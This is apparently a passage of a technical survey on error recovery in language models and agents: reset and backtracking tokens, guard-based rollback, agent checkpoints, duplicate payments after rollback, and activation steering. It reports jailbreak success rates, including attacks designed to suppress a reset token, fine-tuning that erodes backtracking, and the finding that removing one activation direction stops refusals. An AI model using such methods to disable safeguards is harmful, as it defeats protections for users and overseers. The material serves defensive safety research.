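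The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning. The researchers used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to find beginnings of known unsafe replies that were already recognisably unsafe. They trained the model to follow these beginnings with the reset token and a safe reply, but not to write the unsafe beginnings themselves. The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. In some pairs, the preferred text was an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the other was the complete unsafe reply. In other pairs, a plain safe reply was preferred to a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe reply, to discourage needless resets.

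They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts, always taking the most probable token, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the replies. These are the shares it judged unsafe:

| Model and training | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, supervised only | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, supervised only | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, supervised and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% |

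Violations fell from 5.3% with the supervised baseline to 1.5% with the full method for Llama, and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma. Most of the improvement came from preference tuning with DPO, which accounted for 3.3 of the 3.8 percentage points for Llama and 2.9 of the 4.5 for Gemma. DPO without resets did not reduce violations. Preference tuning seems to have helped by making the models use the reset token more often. Llama reset on 0.2% of the prompts after supervised training and 49.9% after DPO, while Gemma went from 2.4% to 60.6%.

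Those rates are far above the share of prompts on which the baselines misbehaved, and the researchers conclude that some resets are false alarms. In one of their examples, the model discards a good refusal and writes another. This may happen because none of the training pairs penalises a reset that leads from one safe reply to another. The model also misses some errors, and in another example it writes a threatening message to the end without resetting.

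False resets slow the system down. On the safety prompts, users waited an average of one second longer for the first token of the final reply, and the system delivered useful tokens about 12% more slowly. An operator can reduce both delays by lowering the reset token's score before the software picks the next token. Lowering the score slightly removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level, but the largest reduction tested roughly doubled the violations. On ordinary prompts the models rarely reset, so throughput barely changed.

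Resets also compare well with resampling. Sampling at temperature 1 raised Llama's violation rate from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. Choosing the safer of two baseline replies still left more violations than taking a single reply from the reset model. An attacker who drew ten replies to each prompt got at least one unsafe reply on 66% of prompts from the Llama baseline and on 16% from the reset model.

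Deliberate attacks also succeeded less often, though the benefit varied. Against Llama, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6% for attacks that supply the opening of the reply, and from 62.5% to 16.5% for attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the prompt. A version of the second attack designed to suppress the reset token still succeeded 21.0% of the time. Long rewritten prompts, unlike anything in the training data, succeeded 37.0% of the time.

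### Replacing a marked passage

A full reset is wasteful when one offensive sentence appears on the third page of a good answer. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to repair only the offending passage. The model emits a marker naming the policy the passage breaks, copies the passage, emits a second marker, and writes a safe replacement. It then continues the reply. The software can use the markers to swap in the replacement, so the user sees a reply with only that passage changed. The original passage, the copy and the replacement all stay in the model's context as it continues.

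The training uses only supervised learning. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, generated 128,000 questions with answers that start well and turn harmful, along with a safe replacement for each harmful passage. Because each policy has its own markers, an operator can adjust how likely each type of correction is. A medical researcher, for example, could turn off the rule against giving medical information.

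The main test gave models replies that began helpfully and then turned toxic. Gemma 2 9B continued with toxic text in 52% of cases, compared with 9% after BSAFE training and 45% after training with the method of Qi and colleagues, which the paper labels "reset". That method teaches a model to go from harmful text to a refusal but gives it no token for deleting text. The result suggests that when harm appears mid-reply, repairing the passage works better than continuing past it. However, the test had only 100 examples, and they resembled BSAFE's training data.

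BSAFE left scores on two mathematics tests almost unchanged, but a later paper found a large loss of quality in ordinary conversation. A stronger model compared replies to chat prompts and chose those from a standard model over those from a model trained on BSAFE's data 71.8% of the time. The later paper, which shares several authors with the BSAFE paper, attributes the loss to generic, low-quality answers in the training data.

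### Deleting the last X tokens

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that emits one token naming the type of violation and a second meaning "delete the last X tokens", where the model chooses X. The model then continues its reply. The software removes those X tokens from the output, so the user sees the text before the violation joined to the text after the command. The model's context keeps everything, including the deleted passage.

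This design avoids copying the harmful passage. It used about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, a saving the researchers estimate at 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues also start training with supervised examples, but they build each one by taking a good answer from the model they intend to train and inserting a harmful passage at a random but plausible point. The original answer then shows exactly how much to delete and how to continue. In the chat comparison, a model trained on this data beat a standard model 49.4% of the time, so the loss of quality had almost disappeared.

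Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own replies, and a language model acting as critic checks them for violations. Each reply earns one of these rewards:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without deleting anything | +1.0 |
| Left a violation in place | −1.0 |
| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1.0 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

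The scheme favours deletion in doubtful cases. Let q be the probability that a passage is harmful, and suppose the rest of the reply is safe. Leaving the passage earns an average reward of 1 − 2q. Deleting it earns an average of 1.5q − 0.5 if the continuation is always good, so deletion is better when q exceeds about 43%. If the continuation is always bad, the threshold is about 65%. A successful correction earns as much as a reply that never went wrong, so the reward discourages harmful drafts only to the extent that corrections fail.

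The researchers tested the result on two sets of conversations from LMSYS, a collection of exchanges with chatbots. In one they inserted a harmful passage in the middle of the reply, and in the other they used harmful requests without any insertion. These are the shares of harmful results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Passage inserted mid-reply | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 81% | 27% |
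| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61% | 25% |
| Circuit breakers | 18% | 20% |
| Supervised backtracking only | 5% | 16% |
| Supervised backtracking and reinforcement learning | 3% | 1% |

Supervised training accounts for nearly all of the improvement on inserted passages, which resemble its training examples. Reinforcement learning matters much more for harmful requests, where the model has to catch text it wrote itself. Replacing the critic, which was right about 98% of the time, with one that was right 82% of the time raised the share of harmful replies to those requests only slightly, to between 2% and 4% across the models tested.

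Circuit breakers are a training method. Developers fine-tune the model to redirect the internal representations behind harmful text, which interrupts the output. The change is part of the weights, and nothing edits the activations during generation. The 3% and 18% in the circuit-breaker row therefore compare two retrained models, not output deletion with activation editing, and provide little evidence about steering vectors or activation capping.

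The test with inserted passages also favours the backtracking models, because their training included similar material. They still outperformed circuit breakers by one to nine percentage points on attacks that their training did not include, such as optimised strings and unusual sampling settings. Sel, Keshava and colleagues also report that circuit breakers produce incoherent text when they trigger, so even a successful intervention leaves the user without a usable reply.

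An ablation, which switches off one part of a method, shows how much of the benefit comes from deletion. On the harmful requests, 24% of one untreated model's replies were harmful, compared with 1% for the fully trained version. Blocking the deletion commands raised the trained model's share to 18%, and blocking them only in the middle of replies raised it to 7%. The trained model evidently still drafts a good deal of harmful text and relies on deleting it.

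### Errors the model does not notice

In all three designs the model must detect its own errors, so any it doesn't recognise stay in the reply. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover from reasoning that slides towards a harmful request so gradually that it's hard to say where it became unsafe. Two reasoning models never recovered before being trained on their own unsafe reasoning. Afterwards, they recovered 23.5% and 37% of the time. This method deletes nothing when the model runs, but a model that uses a deletion command must also recognise the error first.

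Invented facts and reasoning errors may be harder still to catch. Zhang, Chi and colleagues point out that they are less obvious than unsafe text, which is often easy to identify afterwards. If the refund agent has misread the request as covering every order, its reply will be consistent with that misreading and contain nothing to prompt a deletion. A check that compares the refund with the request would catch the error.

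An operator can supply such a detector from outside the model. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a separate guard model alongside an unmodified language model and holds back the latest 40 tokens. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the software deletes those tokens, rewinds the model's stored computation to the point before them, and generates again, up to five times. Unlike the trained designs, this method removes the bad text from the model's context as well as from the output.

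In the best version, the model first writes a short criticism of its mistake, which guides the new text. On a set of safety prompts, harmful replies from Qwen2.5 7B fell from 12.3% to 4.5%. As with Dubey's repair messages, the improvement comes from rollback and prompting together.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a simpler scheme that uses a model to check after every 32 tokens whether the text so far is harmful. If the model flags the text, the software discards the last 32 tokens and resamples from the previous checkpoint. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small classifier triggers deletion, and activation steering guides the replacement.

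### Text the user has already read

Chat services usually stream a reply, showing words as the model produces them, so a user may read text before a deletion command removes it. To prevent this, the software has to hold text back until it can no longer be deleted.

How much text a service must hold back to hide deletions from users depends on the backtracking design. With a buffer of 40 tokens, deleting the last 30 is invisible, but deleting the last 60 removes text the user has already seen. A reset token is harder to hide because it can appear at any point and discards everything before it. No fixed buffer is certain to be long enough, so the service must either hold back the whole reply or accept that some users will see text disappear.

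Holding text back makes users wait. With the 40-token buffer in *CARE*, the average wait was 57 tokens, including the initial 40-token delay and further delays from corrections. *SentGuard* (2026) checks the reply at the end of each sentence and shows the user only text that has passed. This lets the guard assess complete statements, but if a violation becomes clear only over several sentences, the user will already have seen part of it.

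The same problem arises when software acts on an agent's text, since deleting a refund command does not reverse a payment that has already gone through.

### Why training is still necessary

Resampling works with any model whose outputs an operator can see and reject. Reset tokens, BSAFE and the delete command are also forms of output-level recovery, but someone must first change the model's weights so that it learns when to emit them. Sel, Keshava and colleagues used about 800 hours of processor time on data-centre chips for each model. A customer of a hosted model can't add such a command, but could use an external guard if the provider allows replies to be resumed from a chosen point.

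Later training can also weaken a model's ability to backtrack. Sel, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples while limiting how much the training could change the first few tokens of its replies, a protection proposed by Qi and colleagues. Attacks that supplied the start of the reply then succeeded 80.3% of the time. They succeeded 7.7% of the time when the researchers instead limited changes wherever the model was likely to emit a backtracking marker. A developer who fine-tunes a backtracking model therefore needs to check that it still deletes its mistakes.

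## Checkpoint rollback and restart for agents

Deleting text can repair a reply, but it doesn't undo any changes an agent has mistakenly made to files, databases or running programs. Checkpoint rollback and trajectory restart therefore have to restore the agent's environment as well as its context. The main difficulties are deciding how far back to go and handling actions that can't be reversed by restoring a saved state.

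### What a checkpoint must hold

An agent's state has at least five parts. A rollback that mishandles any of them leaves the agent with a false picture of its situation:

| Part of the state | What goes wrong if rollback mishandles it |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent still reads the abandoned steps and builds on their conclusions |
| Memory | Saved notes describe progress that no longer exists |
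| Files | Changes from the abandoned attempt stay on disk, but the agent's context no longer mentions them |
| Processes | A running program keeps data it loaded before the files changed back |
| Permissions | An approval that the agent has already used looks unused |

A rollback should return the conversation, files and processes to the same moment. It should remove the agent's notes about progress, which become false, but keep its notes about what went wrong, which remain useful. Permissions should usually not be rolled back, because a single-use approval must stay used and an operator may want to allow the agent less after an error.

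Existing systems save only part of an agent's state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the message history and the files in the agent's working directory before each model decision. Rewinding reverts changed files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones, but it does not restore running programs or anything outside the directory. For the steps it keeps, the software reads the results from a log instead of rerunning those steps, which avoids repeating their effects.

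Several products already let people rewind an agent. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) lists the agent-building framework LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit, and the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code. It notes that frameworks like LangGraph checkpoint the conversation rather than the state of the whole machine.

### A 20-step task

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the software saves a checkpoint before every step and detects each failure at once, the agent repeats only the steps that fail. Each step then takes 1/0.95 attempts on average, and the whole task takes

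$$\frac{20}{0.95} \approx 21 \text{ steps}$$

Without checkpoints, the agent has to complete 20 steps in a row. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of steps needed to complete k in a row. The agent first completes k − 1, then takes one more step, and with probability 0.05 has to start over, so $E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + 0.05\,E_k$. Solving this for a restart on immediate detection gives

$$E_{20} = \frac{0.95^{-20} - 1}{0.05} \approx 36 \text{ steps}$$

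If nobody notices a failure until the end, every attempt costs the full 20 steps. Only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts succeed, so the expected total is 20/0.358, or about 56 steps. The differences grow quickly with the length of the task:

| Policy | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before every step | 21 | 105 |
| Checkpoint every five steps | 23 | 117 |
| Restart on immediate detection | 36 | about 3,360 |
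| Restart when failure shows only at the end | 56 | about 16,900 |

Saving a checkpoint every five steps works nearly as well as saving one at every step, provided the software still detects failures immediately. At this failure rate, restarting is tolerable only for short tasks. Detecting failures quickly helps even without checkpoints, saving about 20 steps on the shorter task.

### Errors that began earlier

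The calculation assumes that a retry from the last checkpoint has the same 95% chance of success as any other step, which is wrong if the checkpoint already contains an error. Suppose the refund agent writes down the wrong account number at step 4, and step 12 fails because no such account exists. Every checkpoint from step 5 onwards contains the wrong number, so retrying step 12 will fail every time. Going back to just before step 4 discards eight steps that seemed to work, but it gives the agent a chance to succeed.

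The software can't see directly whether a checkpoint is corrupted, but a failed retry is strong evidence. Suppose that after a visible failure there is a 10% chance that the last checkpoint contains the cause. A retry from a sound checkpoint fails 5% of the time, and a retry from a corrupted one always fails. After one failed retry, the probability that the checkpoint is corrupted is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%$$

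After two failed retries it is about 98%. A sensible policy is therefore to retry locally once or twice and then move to an older checkpoint. If the agent misunderstood the original request, only a full restart will help, because every intermediate checkpoint comes after the mistake.

Real failures often start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs from two public collections, using a language model to read each run and record where the error entered. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 20-step task, that would mean an error at about step 4 that becomes visible about 13 steps later. By then, a system that keeps only its last few checkpoints would have discarded the one from before the error.

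Errors also seem to make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for the coding agent SWE-agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that gap may arise because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. But accuracy also fell in experiments that inserted wrong answers into a model's history, which supports a causal effect.

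The same researchers use a simple model to show why repair matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up a hidden error, and a run with a hidden error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and roughly half of those contain an error. If the system has a 25% chance of finding and removing a hidden error at each step, about 60% survive, and most of those are clean. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a long task can tolerate frequent errors if the system removes them soon enough.

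### Detecting a failure and choosing a restore point

In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a message or observation contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the visible failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent, tool or checker flagged some deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief, and the problem returned in a different form.

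The study also used a language model to assess, from records of past runs, which controls could have observed and reached each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored would have reached 74% of the cases. A written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, would have reached 67%, and checking the agent's beliefs against the environment would have reached 43%. Checkpointing could have observed and reached the error in only one run, presumably because a checkpoint detects nothing by itself. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, and no human has checked a sample of the annotations.

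AgentRewind leaves detection and the choice of restore point to the agent. When a check rejects the agent's work, the software prompts it to either repair the current attempt or go back. One tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. A second tool restores the checkpoint the agent selects and requires a note about the abandoned attempt. This approach uses the agent's knowledge of the task, but the agent may not recognise when things went wrong.

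Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, take the decision away from the acting agent. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), lets the agent request a rollback but gives the decision to a separate reviewer, which uses the same language model. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, in case the agent has not noticed a problem. After each review that lets the run continue, it rates the urgency of the next one, ρ, from 0 to 1, and the software waits

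$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps before looking again. With the default limits of 4 and 8, an urgent case gets another review after four steps and a healthy one after eight.

If the reviewer decides to roll back, RIR chooses the restore point in two stages. The model first identifies a stretch of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure. It then compares short summaries of the checkpoints in that stretch and picks the latest one that doesn't contain the cause. In the example above, that would be the checkpoint just before step 4. Restoring it removes the wrong account number and keeps the first three steps. The rule is sound, but it relies on a language model's judgment of whether the cause is absent, which can be wrong.

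Yu and colleagues tested these choices with DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Full RIR completed 76.8% of tasks, compared with 73.4% when only the agent could ask for a review. When reviews also happened at fixed intervals, the figure fell to 69.0%, even though this version reviewed and rolled back more often. RIR also beat versions that always restarted or that chose a checkpoint in a single stage, and it needed fewer steps than either.

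A safety check can also trigger the rollback. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. Simple rules approve or block clear cases, and a language model evaluates the rest. If the result is still uncertain, the model assesses whether the call came from the user's intent or from an instruction planted in outside text, such as a web page. If the source is a planted instruction, the software blocks the call and restores the latest checkpoint, which covers files, the length of the history and stored memory.

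The system also reduces the agent's permissions by one level. It first disables destructive tools, then network tools, then tools that execute code, until the agent can only read. A run of safe actions (for instance, five) restores one level. Restricting permissions helps because the latest checkpoint may already contain the text that misled the agent, in which case restoring it undoes the agent's changes but doesn't remove their cause.

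In tests with simulated tools, Lin and colleagues found that the complete system reduced the share of runs with unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 28.7% for an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. The system included input filters and permission limits as well as rollback, so this result doesn't show how much rollback contributed. In a version where a second agent criticised the first, the share of tasks with a meaningful response also fell, from 86.5% to 77.9%.

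### Rollback compared with continuing and restarting

Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with three alternatives on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements that the agent must satisfy in the same working directory. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one the work does not meet. A run fails after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement.

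In the "continue" condition, the agent keeps working from its current state. In the restart condition, it begins again with clean files and a record of how its earlier attempts failed. The safety review condition continues in place but has a small model block any action it considers unsafe. These are the shares of tasks that each approach completed, averaged over three runs:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
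|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where AgentRewind's gain comes from. The agent had to repair an astronomy software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged, without altering the damaged ones. The continuing agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and it could not recreate them exactly. The restarting agent got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind overwrote the files in the same way, but it returned to the point just before cataloguing and completed the task with its repairs intact.

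The advantage was largest on tasks where the continuing agent had produced long runs. In another test, the researchers took 50 failed runs and tried to rescue each from an identical copy of its final state. Continuing rescued 8% of them and AgentRewind rescued 30%, so most still failed even when the agent could return to any earlier checkpoint.

The main test, MettleBench, favours rollback because many of its tasks involve operations that the agent's tools can't reverse, and its checking program gives the agent a reliable signal that something is wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting. The agents had no limit on steps or tokens, so the comparison does not show which approach does best on a fixed budget.

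Yu and colleagues gave all methods the same interaction budget, but RIR made about ten extra model calls per task on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3. They averaged success over a set of simulated household tasks, a set of research questions that require tools, and ScienceWorld. ReAct is a standard agent with no recovery mechanism, Reflexion adds written lessons from failures, and GA-Rollback is an earlier rollback method.

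| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

RIR did best on average with each of the three models. It lost only once, to Reflexion on the research questions with Qwen3.8-27B, where a limit of 24 steps left little room for a second attempt. GA-Rollback did worse than plain ReAct in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set. On ScienceWorld it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for RIR.

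Rollback can do harm when the system uses it too readily or returns to the wrong point. Yu and colleagues prove a version of the claim that a system that chooses restore points optimally should never do worse than one that can only restart, since it could always choose to restart. GA-Rollback's results suggest that real systems can perform well below that optimum.

### Keeping a memory of the failed attempt

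A rollback that restores everything also erases what the agent learned, so the agent faces the same situation with the same information and may well repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. The remaining four involved shared state that a local restore does not reach.

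A short note about the failure can break this repetition. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the note from AgentRewind, success with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% for continuing without rollback. Success was 65.9% when they restored only the files, and lowest, at 43.9%, when they restored only the conversation, since the agent then worked on files that did not match its history.

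The ScienceWorld results support the same conclusion. ReAct completed 67.9% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3. Rollback without memory raised this to 69.4%, and memory without rollback raised it to 70.5%. Using both raised it to 76.8%, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense if many failures damage both the environment and the agent's understanding of it, since the agent could still fail if only one were repaired.

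Notes that an agent keeps after a rollback can mislead it. A note that the agent has already created a file becomes false when the rollback removes the file. A note that a tool doesn't work may be true only in the circumstances of the failed attempt, and an agent that relies on the note will avoid a tool it needs. If a note gives the wrong cause for the failure, the agent will work on the wrong problem in every later attempt.

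RIR tries to limit these risks by restricting its memory to the goal, reusable facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved and an analysis of the latest failure. The memory omits the agent's current state, which comes from the restored checkpoint. The history describes only past events ("an earlier attempt reached the workshop"). Each new failure analysis replaces the last, so explanations of earlier failures do not accumulate.

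Agents are much more likely to succeed on a retry when they receive a good diagnosis of their failure. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave software agents one more attempt at each of 257 tasks they had failed, and varied only the information the agents received. The tasks involved repairing code, carrying out office workflows and fixing faults in cloud services. The agents completed 2.3% of the tasks with only the evaluator's feedback on the failed attempt, 9.3% with a general summary of the failed run, and 21.8% with a structured diagnosis.

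The PROBE system collects error messages, tool results and the sequence of actions, and uses a language model to identify the cause of the failure. It gives the agent advice only if the evidence supports the diagnosis and the agent can act on it. The advice covers what to revisit, what to do, how to check the result and when to stop. In one case, a cloud service was unreachable because its configuration listed the wrong port, and the agent had submitted its work without testing the connection. PROBE advised the agent to compare the two port numbers, correct any mismatch, test the connection and submit only after the test passed.

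PROBE identified the cause correctly in 65.4% of cases, three times the share it rescued. When agents had failed to check their work, the diagnosis was right in 81 of 83 cases, but agents recovered in only 21. When agents had mishandled a failing tool, they recovered in just 3 of 47 cases, perhaps because they needed a different strategy rather than a local fix. Yet advice can help without identifying the real cause. When agents had failed in preparing or submitting the final work, they recovered in 15 of 35 cases, although the diagnosis was right in only 12.

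Dubey's reruns also succeeded far more often when they included a message naming the failed check. In both studies, much of the benefit seems to come from the added instructions.

### Effects outside the checkpoint

Rollback cannot undo an email or a payment that an agent has already sent, because the email is in someone else's inbox and the payment is in the bank's records. It also erases the agent's record of these actions, so the agent may repeat them.

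Zheng and colleagues demonstrate this with a payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number, makes the transfer and then crashes at a later step. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then generates a different reference number and makes the payment again. Because the numbers differ, the bank doesn't recognize the second payment as a duplicate, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

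Using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, the researchers reproduced the double payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The trials placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so they don't measure how common that situation is. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured an outside action would happen exactly once. Users of these products had reported repeated emails and charges. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding cannot undo outside effects.

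The standard protection against such duplicates is an idempotent request, which has the same effect whether the server receives it once or several times. The caller attaches a key, and the server ignores a second request with the same key. After a restore, an ordinary program can repeat its request exactly, but a language model writes the request again, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes even at temperature 0. If the model also generates the key, the protection fails, as it did with Bob's payment.

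The operator can avoid this by having ordinary software create the key from something that a rollback does not change, such as the order number. The key must be neither too narrow nor too broad. If it contains only the recipient and the amount, the server will reject a second $500 payment that the user wants. The outside service must also support such keys. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, LIMBO, in which adding a key to every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

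An effect log, kept on the operator's side, records each irreversible action and its result where a rollback does not affect them. After a restore, the software compares each new action with the log. Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model for the comparison, since the wording may differ. If the new call means the same as the old one, the software returns the recorded result without acting again (replay). If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch (a fork). They have not yet built or tested this, and the model could mistake a new payment for an old one, or the reverse.

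A log also fails if it is incomplete, as when the agent crashes after the payment but before the software records it. Writing an entry before sending the request partly solves this, because the restored system then finds a payment with an unknown outcome and can check with the bank. Retrying without checking is unsafe because the payment may have succeeded even though the reply never arrived. In UndoBench, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, blind retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

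If an outside effect was wrong, the operator may be able to offset it with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking or reversing a refund. Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. Reversing a refund may fail if the customer has already withdrawn the money, and a follow-up email can correct a mistake but can't undo the disclosure of a secret. Compensating actions also have outside effects, so they need protection against duplication too.

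Software can keep some external effects reversible by delaying them. It holds outgoing emails and payments in a queue, checks them together and releases them once the work has passed. Until then, a rollback can delete them like any other local data. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that works this way. The approach fails when the agent needs an outside response to continue, such as a price from a supplier.

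## How activations are edited during generation

Resampling, backtracking and rollback discard bad output, but a model with a strong tendency to err may produce more of it. Activation editing tries to weaken that tendency, usually with simple arithmetic on the residual stream. The hard parts are finding the right direction for the edit and not changing activations that were already fine.

### Building a steering vector

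A steering vector comes from comparing a model's activations on two sets of examples. For the refund agent, the shop could collect runs in which the agent refunded only the order the customer named, and runs in which it refunded others too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both sets and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
2. Average the recorded vectors within each set.
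3. Subtract the average for the bad runs from the average for the good ones.
4. Divide the result by its length, so that the vector has length one.

With D⁺ for the good set and D⁻ for the bad one, this is

$$d = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad v = \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Suppose activations held two numbers instead of thousands. If the average is (3, 5) on the good runs and (3, 1) on the bad ones, the difference is (0, 4) and v is (0, 1). The first number might track the topic of the conversation. It is the same in both averages, so it cancels out.

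Any other difference between the two sets stays in the vector. If the good runs all involve cheap orders, v will partly represent price, so researchers try to match the sets closely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about a mistake it has made. Each scenario has two versions of the instructions, which differ only in a closing line that tells the model to report truthfully or to deflect.

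In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which computes a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs instead, which makes the vector less noisy. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from the activations largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

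### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The procedure produces a different vector for every layer and token position. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers pick the vector whose edits have the strongest or clearest effect, while others use a statistical measure, such as how similar the vectors are to one another.

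A probe can narrow the choice of layer. If the layer is too early, the model may not yet represent the behaviour clearly, and if it is too late, few layers remain to act on the edit. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the researchers chose layer 40, in the middle of the range where a probe was most accurate and with half the network after it. They built the vector from half of their 100 examples and tested it on the rest. They also ran the same setup with the edit's strength set to zero, to check that any change came from the edit and not the software.

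A probe can find information at a layer even if changing it there would not change behaviour. Herbster and colleagues therefore tried editing each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, looking for the greatest gain in honesty that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. Layer 26 worked best for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. Past layer 30, strong fixed edits for compassion badly damaged coherence.

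Researchers also differ on which tokens' activations to edit. Contrastive activation addition edits activations only at tokens after the prompt, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* edits them at every token, including those in the prompt. Editing activations in the prompt can change how the model interprets the request as well as how it replies.

The strength means little without a scale, because activations differ in size between models and layers. Lu and colleagues measured it relative to the average length of the residual stream at the layer they edited. Herbster and colleagues used the distance between the averages of the two sets. That distance is 4 in the example above, so a strength of 0.5 would move an activation by 2.

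### Adding, removing and capping

Most edits use one of three formulas, in which h is the activation and v is a steering vector of length one. The component of h along v, written h·v, measures how much of the behaviour the activation already contains.

$$\text{Addition:} \quad h' = h + a v$$

$$\text{Removal:} \quad h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

$$\text{Capping:} \quad h' = h - v \min(h \cdot v - t,\ 0)$$

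Addition moves every activation by the same amount, a. Removal sets the component along v to zero. Capping raises the component to t if it is below t and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so in this form it sets a floor, despite its name. Replacing min with max makes it a ceiling.

With v = (0, 1), a = 2 and t = 2, the formulas give these results for two activations:

| Edit | h = (3, 1) | h = (3, 4) |
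|---|---|---|
| Addition | (3, 3) | (3, 6) |
| Removal | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Capping | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |

The first activation has a component of 1, which is below the floor, so capping adds 1. The second has a component of 4, which is well above the floor, so the minimum in the formula is zero and capping leaves it unchanged. Addition still raises it to 6. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of addition, since the same strength can produce quite different amounts of the behaviour in different contexts.

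Removal suits a direction that should not affect the reply. It also erases the difference between the two activations, so later layers lose any useful information along v. For the refund agent, a direction that separates one order from many would be a poor one to remove, because some customers do want to return everything.

### Deciding when to edit

Conditional steering adds a test and edits only when the test is positive. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a version called CAST, which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector makes the edit, for example towards refusal. The condition vector, c, represents the context that calls for the edit, such as a harmful request. The software compares c with the current activation using cosine similarity:

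$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{h \cdot c}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}$$

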